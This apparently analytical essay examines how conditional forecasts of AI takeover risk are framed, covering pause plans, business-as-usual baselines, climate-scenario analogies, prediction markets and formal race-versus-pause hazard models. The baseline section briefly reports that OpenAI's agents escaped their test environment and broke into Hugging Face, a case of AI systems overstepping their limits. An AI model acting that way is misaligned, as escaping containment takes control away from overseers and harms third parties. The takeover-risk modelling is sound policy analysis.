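| The parties carry out the treaty well | | 10% |
| The parties adopt the treaty | 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 50% | 26% |
| A government attempts the treaty | 0.4 × 26% + 0.6 × 75% | about 55% |

One person could consistently give all three figures, and a journalist could report any of them as the risk under the treaty. A government deciding whether to open talks needs the 55%, because it can't guarantee that its attempt will succeed. The 10% is useful to the people designing the treaty because it is the risk that would remain if nothing went wrong.

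In the extreme case, the condition includes the outcome being forecast. Almost anyone would put the risk close to zero "given a pause that lasts until researchers have solved alignment", because that condition excludes most of the ways to fail. Adjectives such as "effective" and "responsible" can have the same effect less obviously. If a forecaster counts a treaty as effective only when it prevents a takeover, the risk under an effective treaty is low by definition.

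*We need breadth-first AI safety plans* describes a related weakness in plans that lay out a single path to safe superintelligence. Each step depends on a condition, and the plan fails if any condition does. The post lists eight such conditions for Google's safety plan of April 2025 and says there are many more. If each of the eight independently had a 90% chance of holding, all eight would hold 43% of the time. The figure would be higher if the conditions tend to hold or fail together, and a company might notice that its plan was failing and change it. Still, an estimate that assumes the plan works as written could leave out more than half of the probability.

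Greenblatt's two Plan A figures may differ because one is for successful cooperation and the other is for attempts at it. In 2025 he took the cooperation as given, whereas Lifland's table in *AI 2040* covers attempts, and presumably the other authors' figures do too. Suppose Greenblatt still thinks the risk is 7% if cooperation lasts, and 45%, his figure for a race, if it collapses. A 32–61% chance of collapse would then produce an overall risk of 19–30%. Lifland's estimate of the chance that a deal fails or badly weakens within five years, 35–40%, is within that 32–61% range. Greenblatt may have had other reasons for the change.

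Loose conditions cause a different problem, because loosening a condition can change the risk as well as the probability. Rodriguez and Cox's summary of an interview with Kokotajlo gives his probability for Plan A or something like it as 5–20%, a little above the 3–15% that *AI 2040* gives Plan A itself. The higher range makes sense because more futures count as "something like" Plan A. But some of those futures will be worse versions of it, with shorter delays or weaker inspections, so the risk should be higher too. Multiplying the probability of the loose version by the risk of the strict one will therefore give too low a figure.

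Comparing rival plans requires the same care. Scott Alexander reports in Astral Codex Ten that Kokotajlo intends Plan A partly as a minimum standard for other proposals. If a politician proposes a ban on datacentres, people should ask whether the politician has a vision of where it leads that is as good as Plan A. But the Plan A scenario assumes that America makes only good choices. A fair comparison would have to assume the same quality of government for both plans, whether wise or ordinary.

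### Asking for a policy instead of a number

Yudkowsky prefers to ask what the minimum necessary and sufficient policy to prevent extinction would be. This question avoids probabilities but has many of the same difficulties. A commenter under *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*, whom a reply identifies as 1a3orn, asked whose policy Yudkowsky meant. The commenter suggested it could be a United Nations treaty, the rules of American regulators, or something "magically transferred into the brains" of the top people at the top companies.

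Another participant answered that if AGI requires models several orders of magnitude larger than today's, the minimum policy is a permanent worldwide halt that China and the United States enforce together. If a training run costing less than $50 million is enough, the participant thought there might be no sufficient policy. This answer specifies who would enforce the policy, but it assumes that AGI leads quickly to superintelligence and that nobody can reliably align superintelligence. 1a3orn had objected to this kind of reasoning because a person's choice of policy follows from their picture of AI, and so draws attention away from that picture.

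1a3orn also asked why there should be a single policy, when several measures might be enough together though none is enough alone. Looking for one decisive measure could favour dramatic actions. A reply pointed out that "X and Y" is a policy too, which seems right. The word "necessary" is harder to defend because, as another commenter observed, if any of 13 measures would work, none of them is necessary. The commenter suggested asking for *a minimal sufficient policy* instead, which fixes this with almost no drawback.

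The longest exchange was about treating prevention as all or nothing. Every policy leaves some chance of extinction, and one commenter could not tell whether Yudkowsky wanted that chance down to 50%, 10%, 1% or zero. Someone else remembered him saying that he would take any solution with a risk of 50% or less, but couldn't find the source. A defender of the question compared it to asking how to fix a door. The defender argued that the useful answer is to replace the broken hinge, and that adding the probability of a new hinge working would only distract. A critic replied that doors are far easier to deal with than the future, and compared the question to asking someone in 1875, 1920 or 1945 for the minimum policy that would stop Germany invading France within 50 years. The critic would rather ask which policies best support peace, and how.

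One participant would count prevention as enough once AI extinction was no longer civilisation's top priority, and another once the risk had fallen to about the background risk of nuclear war. With a threshold like these, readers can use a table of conditional estimates to see which policies meet it. On Lifland's takeover figures, Plan B is enough for someone who accepts a 50% risk, but someone who accepts at most 30% needs Plan A. Whatever the threshold, the plan's conditions still have to be specified, including who acts, how well they comply and what happens at the end.

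The best argument for asking the question is that people who disagree about probabilities may well find that they support the same law. The evidence is only one anecdote, in which a commenter recalled that a fruitless argument about the value of free speech turned into agreement once he described the mechanisms he wanted on social media.

### What "business as usual" includes

"Business as usual" has at least three meanings in discussions of AI. It can mean that someone builds superintelligence with today's techniques under today's conditions, which might be called the frozen present. It can mean that techniques change while today's laws and company commitments stay in place (the current rules). It can also mean that governments and companies keep reacting to events much as they have so far (the current course).

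Suppose a forecaster puts the risk at 80% in the frozen present, 70% under the current rules, 60% on the current course and 20% under a pause. A pause would reduce the risk by 60 percentage points compared with the frozen present, but by only 40 compared with the current course. A campaigner who starts from 80% therefore overstates the pause's benefit over the current course by 20 points, or 50%.

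The frozen present is the least realistic of the three, because techniques will change before anyone builds superintelligence. A risk estimate that assumes it may overstate the risk of the current course, or understate it if the newer techniques are less safe. Anthropic considers both possibilities for a future in which AI systems build their own successors. The systems might discover new ways to solve alignment, or the occasional misalignment in today's models might compound over generations until people lose control.

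A different drawback of the current course is that it already includes some futures with a pause. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a serious incident will provoke a pause without any further campaigning, and that the risk is 20% with a pause and 80% without one. The risk on the current course is then 0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 80% = 62%. If someone lists "business as usual" and "a pause" as separate paths and gives each a weight, they count the futures with a provoked pause twice. To avoid this, they need to list the futures without any pause as a separate path.

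The baseline can move quickly, as it did in 2026. In June, Anthropic wrote that it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did so too. The same month, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, citing national security, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic is sounding the alarm on the next generation of AI*. Then OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development in response, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

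A forecaster who wrote "business as usual" in May could reasonably have meant that no leading company would stop for safety reasons, but by September OpenAI had done so. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that it had stopped one kind of training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. It released its GPT-6 Astra model on 3 September. This hardly resembles the pauses that people usually have in mind when they give a low risk. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in a blog post quoted by Axios that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer.

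Not all reactions reduce the danger of an AI takeover. The Commerce Department restricted who could use two models but did not limit how fast anyone could train the next ones. A forecaster who wants a stable baseline has to date it and list what it includes. For example, the baseline could be the laws and company commitments in force on 1 October 2026, with no new agreement between states and no further pauses.

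### How climate science handles its pathways

Climate scientists have decades of experience with conditional projections. In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations' climate body, published 40 scenarios of future emissions and declined to say which were more likely. Its 2001 assessment projected warming of 1.4 to 5.8°C by 2100 across the whole range of scenarios and climate models.

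The climatologist Stephen Schneider objected in *Nature* that year. He argued that policymakers need to know how likely dangerous warming is, and that if experts don't supply probabilities, other people will make up their own. They might, for instance, treat every scenario as equally likely, and the estimated likelihood of dangerous warming would depend heavily on such choices. Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had worked on the scenarios, replied that probabilities in the natural sciences rest on repeated experiments, and nobody can repeat the future of a society. Each scenario also links assumptions about population, growth and technology, which people can't vary one at a time. They feared that invented probabilities would make expert opinion look like knowledge.

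*AI 2040* in effect follows Schneider in publishing plan weights next to its risk figures. The weights show why Grübler and Nakicenovic were worried, since five people who had worked on the same scenario gave Plan D anything from 25% to 50%. Leaving the weights out can also cause problems, as a later dispute in climate science showed.

That dispute was about RCP8.5, a high-emissions pathway named for its 8.5 watts of extra heating per square metre in 2100. As Hausfather explains in *The high-emissions ‘RCP8.5’ global warming scenario* (2019), people often called it "business as usual", which suggested that it was the likely result without a concerted effort to cut emissions. Critics thought it assumed an implausibly large expansion of coal use. In *Emissions* (2020), Hausfather and Peters urged colleagues to stop presenting the worst case as the most likely one. The scenarios came without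 probabilities, so readers had inferred one from the label, much as Schneider had feared.

Not everyone welcomed the correction. Mann (2020), in *The STORY about the ‘business as usual’ story is misleading*, complained that Hausfather had already argued for about 3°C of warming under business as usual, while past IPCC projections suggested 3–5°C. Mann also complained that a newspaper column dismissing the need for rapid cuts had relied on Hausfather. The climate scientist Gavin Schmidt, in *BAU wow wow* (2020), was happy to drop the term but didn't think the change was very substantive. He has a point, because the warming under RCP8.5 is the same whatever people call it, but the name affects how likely readers think the pathway is, and so how much warming they expect.

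A worry like Mann's applies to AI. If a forecaster lowers the estimated risk under business as usual because companies now react to incidents, someone may quote the lower figure as proof that those reactions are unnecessary.

A climate pathway gives the emissions for each year but doesn't depend on which treaty or tax produced them. Scientists can therefore estimate the warming on a pathway without deciding whether governments will keep their promises, and leave that question to people who study governments. Forecasters of AI risk could usefully split their estimates in the same way, with one figure for the probability that an attempted policy produces a given development path and another for the probability of catastrophe on that path.

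The comparison with climate scenarios fails in two ways. First, AI development has no measure equivalent to emissions. Scientists can check emissions records to see which pathway the world is closest to. They were still arguing after 2020 about how well RCP8.5 matched emissions to date, but both sides could use the same records. The length of the tasks that AI systems can complete is one candidate for such a measure, but Anthropic reports that the evaluation organisation METR could only put Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model at "at least" 16 hours, near the top of what METR's tasks can measure. Second, task length doesn't itself cause harm. A tonne of carbon dioxide causes the same warming whoever emits it, but the danger from an AI system depends on its goals, the safeguards around it and who controls it.

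Scientists have also tested the physics linking emissions to warming. They have measured how carbon dioxide absorbs heat in laboratories, and after Mount Pinatubo erupted in 1991, modellers forecast the resulting global cooling before most of it had happened. Nobody has tested a theory of how a development path leads to an AI takeover. Climate projections rely on expert judgement mainly for the choice of pathway, while Lifland's figures of 28% for Plan A and 75% for Plan D rest entirely on judgement.

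## Observing a pause and choosing one

Even when a forecaster specifies every detail of a pause, "the risk given a pause" can mean two things. The observational reading is the probability of catastrophe in worlds where governments happen to adopt the pause. The intervention reading is the probability of catastrophe if someone puts the pause in place by choice, with everything before it left as it is. These are usually written P(C | pause) and P(C | do(pause)).

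*Futarchy's fundamental flaw* (2025), by the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight, illustrates the difference with vitamin D. People with high vitamin D levels are only about 56% as likely to die in a given year as people with low levels, but they are also richer, thinner and less likely to smoke. Randomised trials suggest that the vitamin itself might reduce the risk of death a little. A life insurer can use the 56% figure because it only needs to predict who will die, but someone deciding whether to take vitamin D needs the trials, which estimate the effect of taking it.

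The same confusion can arise with an AI pause, as FutureSearch's *Introducing Decision Forecasts* (2026) shows. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, asked the AI model Claude Opus 5 how likely AI was to cause more than $1 billion in damage if the United States legislated a pause on frontier training before the end of 2026, and how likely if it didn't. The model answered 62% and 8%. It put the chance of such a law at only 1.5%, and explained that Congress and a pro-AI administration would pass one within weeks only after a severe shock. That shock would account for both the law and the damage, so the two answers don't show that a pause makes a disaster about eight times as likely, though most people would read them that way. FutureSearch considers the 62% a well-reasoned answer to the question, but worse than useless to a politician deciding whether to back the law.

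### A pause that halves the risk and seems to do nothing

Suppose AI proves visibly dangerous in 30% of possible worlds, and governments in those worlds have a 50% chance of pausing. In the other 70%, the chance of a pause is 5%. Suppose also that a pause halves the risk of catastrophe, from 60% to 30% in the dangerous worlds and from 20% to 10% in the others.

| | Share of all worlds | Risk of catastrophe |
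|---|---|---|
| Visibly dangerous, pause | 15% | 30% |
| Visibly dangerous, no pause | 15% | 60% |
| Other worlds, pause | 3.5% | 10% |
| Other worlds, no pause | 66.5% | 20% |

A pause happens in 18.5% of worlds, and the observed risk in those worlds is (15 × 30% + 3.5 × 10%) / 18.5, or about 26%. In the remaining 81.5%, the risk is (15 × 60% + 66.5 × 20%) / 81.5, or about 27%. From these two figures alone, a pause would appear to achieve almost nothing.

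To find the effect of imposing a pause, we average the risk across all worlds, weighting each kind of world by how common it is. With a pause everywhere, the risk is 0.3 × 30% + 0.7 × 10% = 16%. With no pause anywhere, it is 0.3 × 60% + 0.7 × 20% = 32%. Imposing a pause lowers the risk by 16 percentage points, while the observed figures differ by about one percentage point.

The observed figures are so close because about 81% of the worlds with a pause are dangerous, compared with 18% of the worlds without one. If governments in the less dangerous worlds had a 1% chance of pausing instead of 5%, the observed risk would be 29% with a pause and 27% without, so the bias would make a policy that halves the risk everywhere look harmful.

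In general, let z stand for the state of the world before the decision, including everything that affects both the decision and the risk. Then

P(C | pause) = Σ P(C | pause, z) × P(z | pause)

P(C | do(pause)) = Σ P(C | pause, z) × P(z)

where Σ means adding up over all the states. The formulas differ only in their weights. The observational reading weights each state by how common it is among worlds with a pause, and the intervention reading by how common it is overall. If nothing affects both the decision and the risk, and the catastrophe can't itself bring about the pause, the two readings agree.

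The formula for an unconditional estimate needs observational figures. In the example, these figures give 0.185 × 26% + 0.815 × 27%, or about 27%, which is correct. The intervention figures would give 0.185 × 16% + 0.815 × 32%, or about 29%. So the overall takeover risk of 61% calculated earlier from Lifland's table is right only if his figures describe the worlds in which each plan gets attempted. If they describe what would happen if someone imposed each plan, the true average could be higher or lower than 61%.

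A campaigner needs the intervention reading, and may need it separately for each kind of world. A campaign that makes a pause one percentage point more likely in every world lowers the overall risk by 0.16 percentage points. The same increase lowers the risk by 0.3 points within worlds where the danger is already visible and by 0.1 points within the others, so a campaign that only changes minds where the danger is visible should use the 0.3 figure for those worlds.

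### Competent governments and well-chosen pauses

The bias can also make a pause look more effective than it is. Competent governments may be more likely to pause and also more likely to handle AI well whether or not they do. Suppose 30% of worlds have competent governments, which have a 50% chance of pausing, while governments in the other worlds have a 5% chance. With or without a pause, the risk is 10% under competent governments and 40% under the others. The observed risk is then about 16% in worlds with a pause and 34% in worlds without one, even though the overall risk would be 31% whether every government paused or none did.

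Comparisons between the 2025 plans that Greenblatt ranked by political will are open to this bias. A world with enough will for his Plan A would probably also have better regulators and more careful companies, so the fall in takeover risk from Plan E to Plan A reflects both the plan and the sort of world that would adopt it. A lobbyist who talked a reluctant president into signing Plan A's treaty shouldn't expect the whole reduction. The unusually wise America that Astral Codex Ten describes in *AI 2040* would presumably also do better than the real one under Plan C.

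Governments may also pause only when they have reason to expect a pause to work. *Conditional prediction markets are evidential, not causal*, a 2024 LessWrong post by the user philh, gives the example of an imaginary law that would raise the chance of high sales of Crocs shoes from 5% to either 8% or 10%, with equal probability. The president commissions a study to find out which, and signs the law only if the answer is 10%. The chance of high sales is then 10% in worlds with the law, but passing it without the study would give 9% on average. Similarly, a government that pauses only after its inspectors have shown that they can catch cheats would make pauses in general look better than they are.

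All of these biases can be present at once, and their balance depends on how a forecaster expects a pause to come about. A forecaster who expects governments to pause in a panic after a disaster should give a higher observational figure than one who expects years of patient diplomacy, even if they agree about what a pause would do. It is seldom clear whether a published figure is conditional on observing a pause or on choosing one. Rodriguez and Cox report Kokotajlo's 15% risk of total catastrophe as "conditional on Plan A", which could mean either. Lifland's condition that someone attempts a plan from early 2029 is ambiguous in the same way.

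### Betting on policies

People have argued about the two readings mostly in connection with prediction markets, where traders buy contracts that pay $1 if an event happens. If a contract sells for 27 cents, the traders as a group presumably think the event is about 27% likely. In a conditional prediction market, a contract might pay $1 if AI causes a disaster after Congress passes a pause, and refund everyone if Congress doesn't pass one. Marginal Revolution's *From Prediction Markets to Decision Markets and Beyond* (2026) explains the refund with a contract on whether Democrats would win a race if their candidate, Platner, dropped out. Traders don't need to predict whether he will drop out, only how the race would go if he did.

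The economist Robin Hanson proposed in 1999 that organisations use betting-market prices to advise their decisions. He later called the use of this idea in government futarchy. A futarchy would define a measure of national welfare, let people bet on that measure with and without each proposed policy, and adopt a policy if the bets priced welfare higher with it than without it. For AI, the measure would have to be something short of extinction, because no one could collect winnings after extinction.

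Hanson's proposal assumes that the difference between the two prices measures what a policy would do. Even if the prices are perfect probabilities, they are observational, and *Prediction market does not imply causation* (Dynomight, 2022) gives several ways they can mislead. Suppose emissions are more likely to rise in worlds where countries sign a climate treaty. The treaty might be counterproductive, or rising emissions might frighten voters into demanding a treaty. In 2022 a play-money market implied an 18% chance that someone would launch a nuclear weapon that year if NATO declared a no-fly zone in Ukraine, and 5.4% if it didn't. Dynomight thought the difference was probably because NATO and Russian planes would clash, but a declaration would also have revealed that NATO's leaders were aggressive and likely to take other risks. *Prediction Markets are Confounded* (Anders_H, 2015) had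 already used the general argument against futarchy.

In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson replies that he has discussed this problem since 1999 under the name "decision selection bias", and that it arises only when traders set a price, new information comes out, and someone then uses that information to make the decision. If the decision-maker knows nothing that the traders don't, the bias disappears. In *Decision Selection Bias*, an earlier post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he gives an example in which prices favour keeping a chief executive whom the company should dismiss, but he designed it as a worst case and considers serious distortions rare.

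They may well be rare for companies. An AI pause fits Hanson's sequence closely because, in the most likely case, traders set a price in January, an AI system causes a serious incident in June, and Congress votes for a pause in July.

Dynomight argues that letting the market make the decision does not avoid the problem, and gives an example with two coins. The organiser of a market promises to flip whichever coin has the more expensive contracts, to pay $1 per contract if that coin lands heads, and to refund everyone who bet on the other. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B is a trick coin with a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails. Coin A is slightly the better choice, but a trader who expects others to find out which way coin B lands should pay more for B, because if they learn that it always lands tails, its price will collapse and the trader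 will get a refund.

Bolton Bailey turned this into a real market and announced that the truth about coin B would come out a day before the close. Traders bid B far above A until then, but prices were right by the end. Dynomight then described a version in which the distortion can last until the end. Each day there is a 1 in 30 chance that the market closes and a 1 in 30 chance that the organiser reveals the truth. Coin B would land heads in about 74% of the games where it gets flipped, so traders should bid it up to 74 cents instead of 59. Hanson accepts that both versions distort prices badly, and answers that people should avoid running markets this way.

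Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objected in the comments under *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* that the argument fails for a trader whose own bid changes the decision. A trader who knows nothing special about coin B can't make its price the highest and then treat that price as evidence that someone else has investigated the coin. Soares thinks the best option may therefore still have the highest price, but he concedes that prices for options people are unlikely to choose can be far from what would happen if someone chose them. This matters for AI because a coordinated pause is unlikely, and forecasters want to know how much risk it would leave, as well as whether it is the best option.

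Dynomight also claims to prove that no change to the payouts can solve the problem. In the proof, two traders agree completely about what will happen in the worlds where a market leads to a pause, but disagree about what a pause would do in the others. Their bets are refunded in those other worlds, so both will pay the same price under any payout rule, and the price can't reflect their disagreement. One commenter replied that futarchy doesn't need every price to be a true causal estimate, as long as the better policy has the better price. That may make the ranking of policies reliable in some cases, but the price levels remain unreliable. The problem also seriously limits how useful these markets are to anyone campaigning for a pause, since the campaign is only needed in worlds where governments would not otherwise adopt one.

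A later post, *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern*, argues that markets can create the bias without any outside information. Suppose traders believe a country builds a giant bronze bull in Times Square only when its economy is strong. Contracts on national welfare if the bull is built will then trade at a high price, and the market will approve a wasteful statue. A useful bailout could be rejected for the opposite reason, because approving it would suggest a crisis was near. Similarly, if traders think a market would approve a pause on AI only when AI is dangerous, they will expect bad outcomes if there is a pause, and the resulting low prices will count against it.

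The post offers thin evidence. It cites a study of Ford's internal markets, in which employees bet on whether customers would like a new car feature if the company tested it. Features with low and middling market prices did worse than those prices implied, perhaps because employees assumed that any feature worth testing must have some merit. But the study notes that Ford may have cancelled the bets on features it never tested.

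### Repairs, and a decision taken only once

Randomising the decision is the most reliable fix. Dynomight suggests that the decision-maker roll a 20-sided die. On a 1 to 19, everyone gets a refund and the decision-maker chooses freely, perhaps after consulting the prices. On a 20, the bets stand and the decision-maker flips a coin to choose. Traders then have to price each option as if chance had imposed it, so the prices should match the 16% and 32% in the worked example.

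The bets should stand only when the coin decides. If a government flipped a coin 5% of the time but let all the bets stand, the observed risks in the example would be about 25% with a pause and 27.5% without. The gap would grow from about one point to under three, but the true effect is 16 points.

An organisation that makes hundreds of small decisions can make a few of them at random without much harm. An AI pause is a much larger decision. If a government would have chosen correctly, there is a 1 in 40 chance that the die roll and coin flip lead to the wrong choice instead. If the wrong choice adds 16 percentage points of risk, randomising raises the risk of catastrophe by 0.4 points. A better estimate might be worth that, but it is hard to imagine a legislature agreeing, or traders believing that it would abide by the coin flip. A commenter under *No, Futarchy Doesn't Have This EDT Flaw*,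 a post defending randomisation, adds that it works only for decision-makers who opt in. A research group can set up a market on a treaty between America and China, but it can't commit either country to a die roll.

Traders also have more incentive to manipulate prices when bets rarely settle. *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* gives the example of a contractor whose bets settle 1% of the time, while officials follow the prices 80% of the time. The contractor could afford to risk about 160 times the value of the contract on pushing up its own price in the market. An AI company with a lot to lose from a pause would have a similar incentive.

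Hanson suggests a milder version, in which a government randomly rejects about 5% of the proposals it would otherwise have adopted. Failing to make a change usually does less harm than making one nobody wanted. A reader asked whether bets would then have to be conditional on the rejection being random, and the worked example suggests they would. The random rejections would come from worlds where governments wanted to pause. Most of those worlds are dangerous, and the average risk across all of them is about 52% without a pause and 26% with one. Comparing these figures gives the causal effect of a pause, but only for governments that were going to pause anyway. If the bets covered every world without a pause, random rejections would be a small share of those worlds, and the observed risk without a pause would barely move from 27%.

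Hanson's other fix is to give traders the decision-maker's information. Officials could publish what they know or trade in the market themselves, and they could announce the timing of the decision just beforehand, so that no news arrives between the price and the vote. In the worked example, traders who knew they were in a dangerous world would put the risk of catastrophe at 30% with a pause and 60% without, and the observational and intervention readings would agree. For a decision with no fixed date, Hanson would open a market before each possible decision, with waiting as an additional option.

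This could work for a scheduled vote in Congress. It works less well if the relevant information is classified or belongs to an AI company, and voters might not like officials betting on a disaster they are supposed to prevent. The estimate also comes too late for a foundation choosing today whether to fund work on verifying a pause in 2029, because the prices won't be available until the morning the pause is signed.

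Other fixes need less cooperation from governments. A market could cover a pause in the next month and a disaster two years later, so that the disaster couldn't cause the pause, though hidden common causes could still affect both. Forecasters could give separate estimates for worlds with and without some shared cause, such as a warning incident. Dynomight dislikes this method because forecasters must include every factor that influences both the policy and the outcome, and leave out anything the policy affects. Hanson has also proposed election markets that count only if the vote is nearly tied, when the result is close to random. A pause that passed by one vote might offer a similar comparison, but it would probably have weaker support and worse enforcement than one that passed easily.

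FutureSearch has instead tried telling its AI forecaster to imagine being in the room with someone who will decide soon, and to treat each option as a separate hypothetical in which other people react realistically. The company says this produces causal forecasts if a specific person is deciding, supplies the context, will decide soon and can't easily reverse the decision. A grant-maker usually meets these conditions. Congress often doesn't, because it is a large committee that may take years and can repeal its own laws, and a coordinated pause needs at least two governments. FutureSearch says it did not fix its own example about AI legislation, and its evidence that the method works elsewhere is mostly its staff's impression of the forecaster's reasoning.

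### Wording a forecast so that readers know which reading it uses

A forecaster can ask for the intervention reading in words, without a market. The forecaster should state the date of the decision and what people know about AI by then, because the hypothetical pause doesn't change these, and whether the government is the one we have or an unusually capable one. The risk figure should include reactions to the pause, such as Chinese developers catching up, because they are among its effects. The figure for no pause has to use the same reading and starting point, or the difference between the two figures will mean very little.

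Someone who held the views in the worked example could write: "If Congress narrowly passed a pause next month, with no new evidence about how dangerous AI is, I would put the risk at 16%. If it narrowly rejected the same bill, I would say 32%. Across all futures in which governments eventually pause, I would say 26%, because most of those pauses follow signs of serious danger." A reader deciding whether to support the bill needs the 16% and 32% estimates, while the 26% estimate applies to a reader who learns of a pause but not the reasons for it.

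## Risk under racing and pausing in formal models

In a formal model of AI risk, the modeller chooses how fast each developer or country moves and then calculates the chance of catastrophe. Because the modeller imposes each policy, the results follow the intervention reading by construction. The modeller must also assign a number to every factor that matters, including how dangerous AI is and how quickly safety research reduces that danger.

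### Hazard rates

Models of this kind often start from a hazard rate, the chance that a catastrophe happens in a given month if it hasn't happened already. The monthly hazards add up to a cumulative hazard H, and the probability of catastrophe over the whole period is 1 − e^(−H). A hazard of 1% a month for a year gives H = 0.12 and a probability of about 11%. A probability of 75% corresponds to H = 1.39.

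The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes two kinds of risk. State risk builds up as long as the world stays in a dangerous condition, as with the risk of nuclear war. Step risk comes from a transition, such as building the first superintelligence, and doesn't grow if the transition comes later. A delay is worthwhile if it lowers step risk by more than it raises state risk.

McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, applied this test to superintelligence. McAleese guessed that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of alignment work would lower this by about one percentage point. Waiting a year would add only about 0.003 percentage points of state risk from sources such as nuclear war, climate change and asteroids, so the reduction in risk from AI would be roughly 300 times the increase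 in state risk.

Other dangerous technologies are a more serious objection to delay, because an aligned superintelligence might help people manage them. Using estimates from Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*, McAleese puts the risk from engineered pandemics and other new technologies at about 8% this century, and concludes that a higher or rising figure could justify building superintelligence sooner. But 8% spread evenly over a century is 0.08 percentage points a year, less than a tenth of the one point a year that alignment work is assumed to remove. On these figures, delay lowers total risk for as long as alignment work continues at that rate. McAleese supports the rate with an estimate that alignment would take about 50 years to solve, but that estimate restates the same assumption and isn't independent evidence for it.

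### A race and a mutual pause between two countries

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models a leading country and a follower during AI's takeoff period, which runs from the first AI that can automate machine learning engineering to the first that surpasses human scientists in every field.

The first is progress. Each country's computing power doubles every six months, whatever its policy. The leader divides its share among customers, capability research and safety research. At full speed, half goes to capability research and 5% to safety research. Better AI also speeds up research. A full-speed takeoff lasts 18 months.

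Second, safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S, which grows by 0.086 a month at full speed. Third, this knowledge reduces the hazard:

hazard = (state hazard + step hazard × speed of progress) × e^(−S)

A year of ordinary safety research raises S by 1.03, which cuts the hazard at every later stage to about 36% of what it would have been. During a pause, step hazard stops, state hazard continues, and S keeps growing. If the leader also moves its computing power from capability research to safety, the safety share rises from 5% to 55%. Learning then runs about 2.2 times as fast by Gan's formula, and a year of it cuts later hazards to about 11% of what they would have been. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so takeoff goes faster afterwards and leaves less time to learn.

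The fourth part is the follower, which starts six months behind the leader and learns about safety half as fast. About 81% of its initial progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader, and this source disappears as the follower catches up. If the leader stopped, the follower would need 12 months to close the gap.

| | 18-month takeoff | 36-month takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both countries race | 80% | 87% |
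| Both pause for 24 months | 6.7% | 26.1% |
| Both pause for 36 months | 2.3% | 10.3% |

These are the probabilities that either country's AI causes a catastrophic failure or a loss of control before the first country completes takeoff. The pause rows assume that both countries comply throughout, so they give the risk under a treaty that is carried out well, not the risk if a government attempts one.

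### Which numbers went in

Gan took the main targets from AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which proposes domestic limits on AI development. The paper supposes, "for the sake of example", that a full-speed takeoff lasts 1.5 years and carries a 75% chance of AI takeover. It supposes that the chance could fall to around 40% if outside assessors estimated each company's risk and the government capped it. It also puts the American lead at four to eight months and supposes that China would catch up in about a year if the United States halted.

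Gan therefore chose the 75% risk for a single racing country rather than deriving it. Adding the follower produces the 80%, of which 67 points come from the leader's AI and 13 from the follower's. The model also produces the pause figures of 6.7% and 2.3%, but they depend heavily on the value of 0.086 for the productivity of safety research. Gan chose that value so that a 12-month pause by one country, with ordinary safety research and no growth in computing power, would reduce the risk from 75% to 40%. The AI Futures Project's 40% described a cap on risk, and Gan acknowledges that applying it to a pause is an assumption. If Gan had aimed for 60% instead, the fitted productivity would be less than half as high, and the risk after a long pause would be higher.

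Gan refitted the model for the right-hand column of the table so that a single racing country still faces a 75% risk, so the column isn't evidence that a slow takeoff is more dangerous. A 36-month takeoff gives researchers twice as long to learn, so AI has to be more dangerous without what they learn for the total to stay at 75%. By the end of a full-speed takeoff, it is about 20 times as dangerous without that knowledge as with it, compared with about five times in the 18-month version. The follower learns more slowly, which leaves it with much less protection than it needs. Its AI accounts for 8.9 of the 10.3 percentage points of risk that remain after a 36-month pause.

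### What happens after the first country arrives

All the figures in the table are based on the assumption that the danger from both countries ends when the first one completes takeoff, perhaps because it uses its AI to neutralise the other's. Gan calls this a substantive assumption. If the follower's takeoff continues, the risk after a 24-month mutual pause is 79% instead of 7%.

This assumption also changes which policy is best for a leader acting alone while the follower races.

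| Leader's policy | Risk if the first arrival ends the danger | Risk if the follower continues |
|---|---|---|
| Full-speed race | 80% | 99% |
| 12-month pause with extra safety research | 29% | 94% |
| 5% of computing to capability research, 25% to safety | 41% | 86% |
| 0.85% to capability research, 25% to safety | 67% | 67% |
| Cap on monthly risk | 97% | 99% |

The 12-month pause has the lowest risk in the first column. In the second, the slowest steady pace has the lowest risk, and the pause is only slightly better than racing. Someone who doubts that the first country could or would neutralise its rival's AI should therefore prefer the slowest steady pace to the pause, even if they accept everything else in the model.

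The cap on monthly risk does worse than an open race in the first column. It lowers the risk from the leader's own AI from 75% to 65% by slowing the leader late in takeoff, when AI is most capable. But the follower can then nearly catch up and add a highly capable, poorly protected system of its own. The AI Futures Project favours a cap partly because it slows development late, when extra time is most valuable. The Project would relax the cap if China accelerated, so its proposal differs somewhat from the policy modelled here. Still, Gan's result is a good reason to include the foreign response when judging a domestic policy.

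### Whether the pause would hold

Gan separately models whether countries would comply, using a game in which each can secretly resume development. Chips accumulate during a pause, so a country that cheats later can catch up faster. A follower that cheats on the first day needs 12 months to catch up with the paused leader, but after a year of compliance it needs 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7. Deterring cheating takes more monitoring when there is less time to detect it, and eventually the monitoring costs more than a country gains from the agreement.

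With Gan's illustrative costs and benefits, this happens at month 18.9 of a 36-month pause. The 2.3% in the table therefore describes a pause that the countries in the same paper's main example would stop supporting about halfway through. Halving the cost of monitoring extends cooperation to month 31.8, and an enforceable promise to match each other's safety research extends it to month 25.5. A 24-month pause may avoid the problem, because by month 18 only six months remain and the follower would need about seven to catch up.

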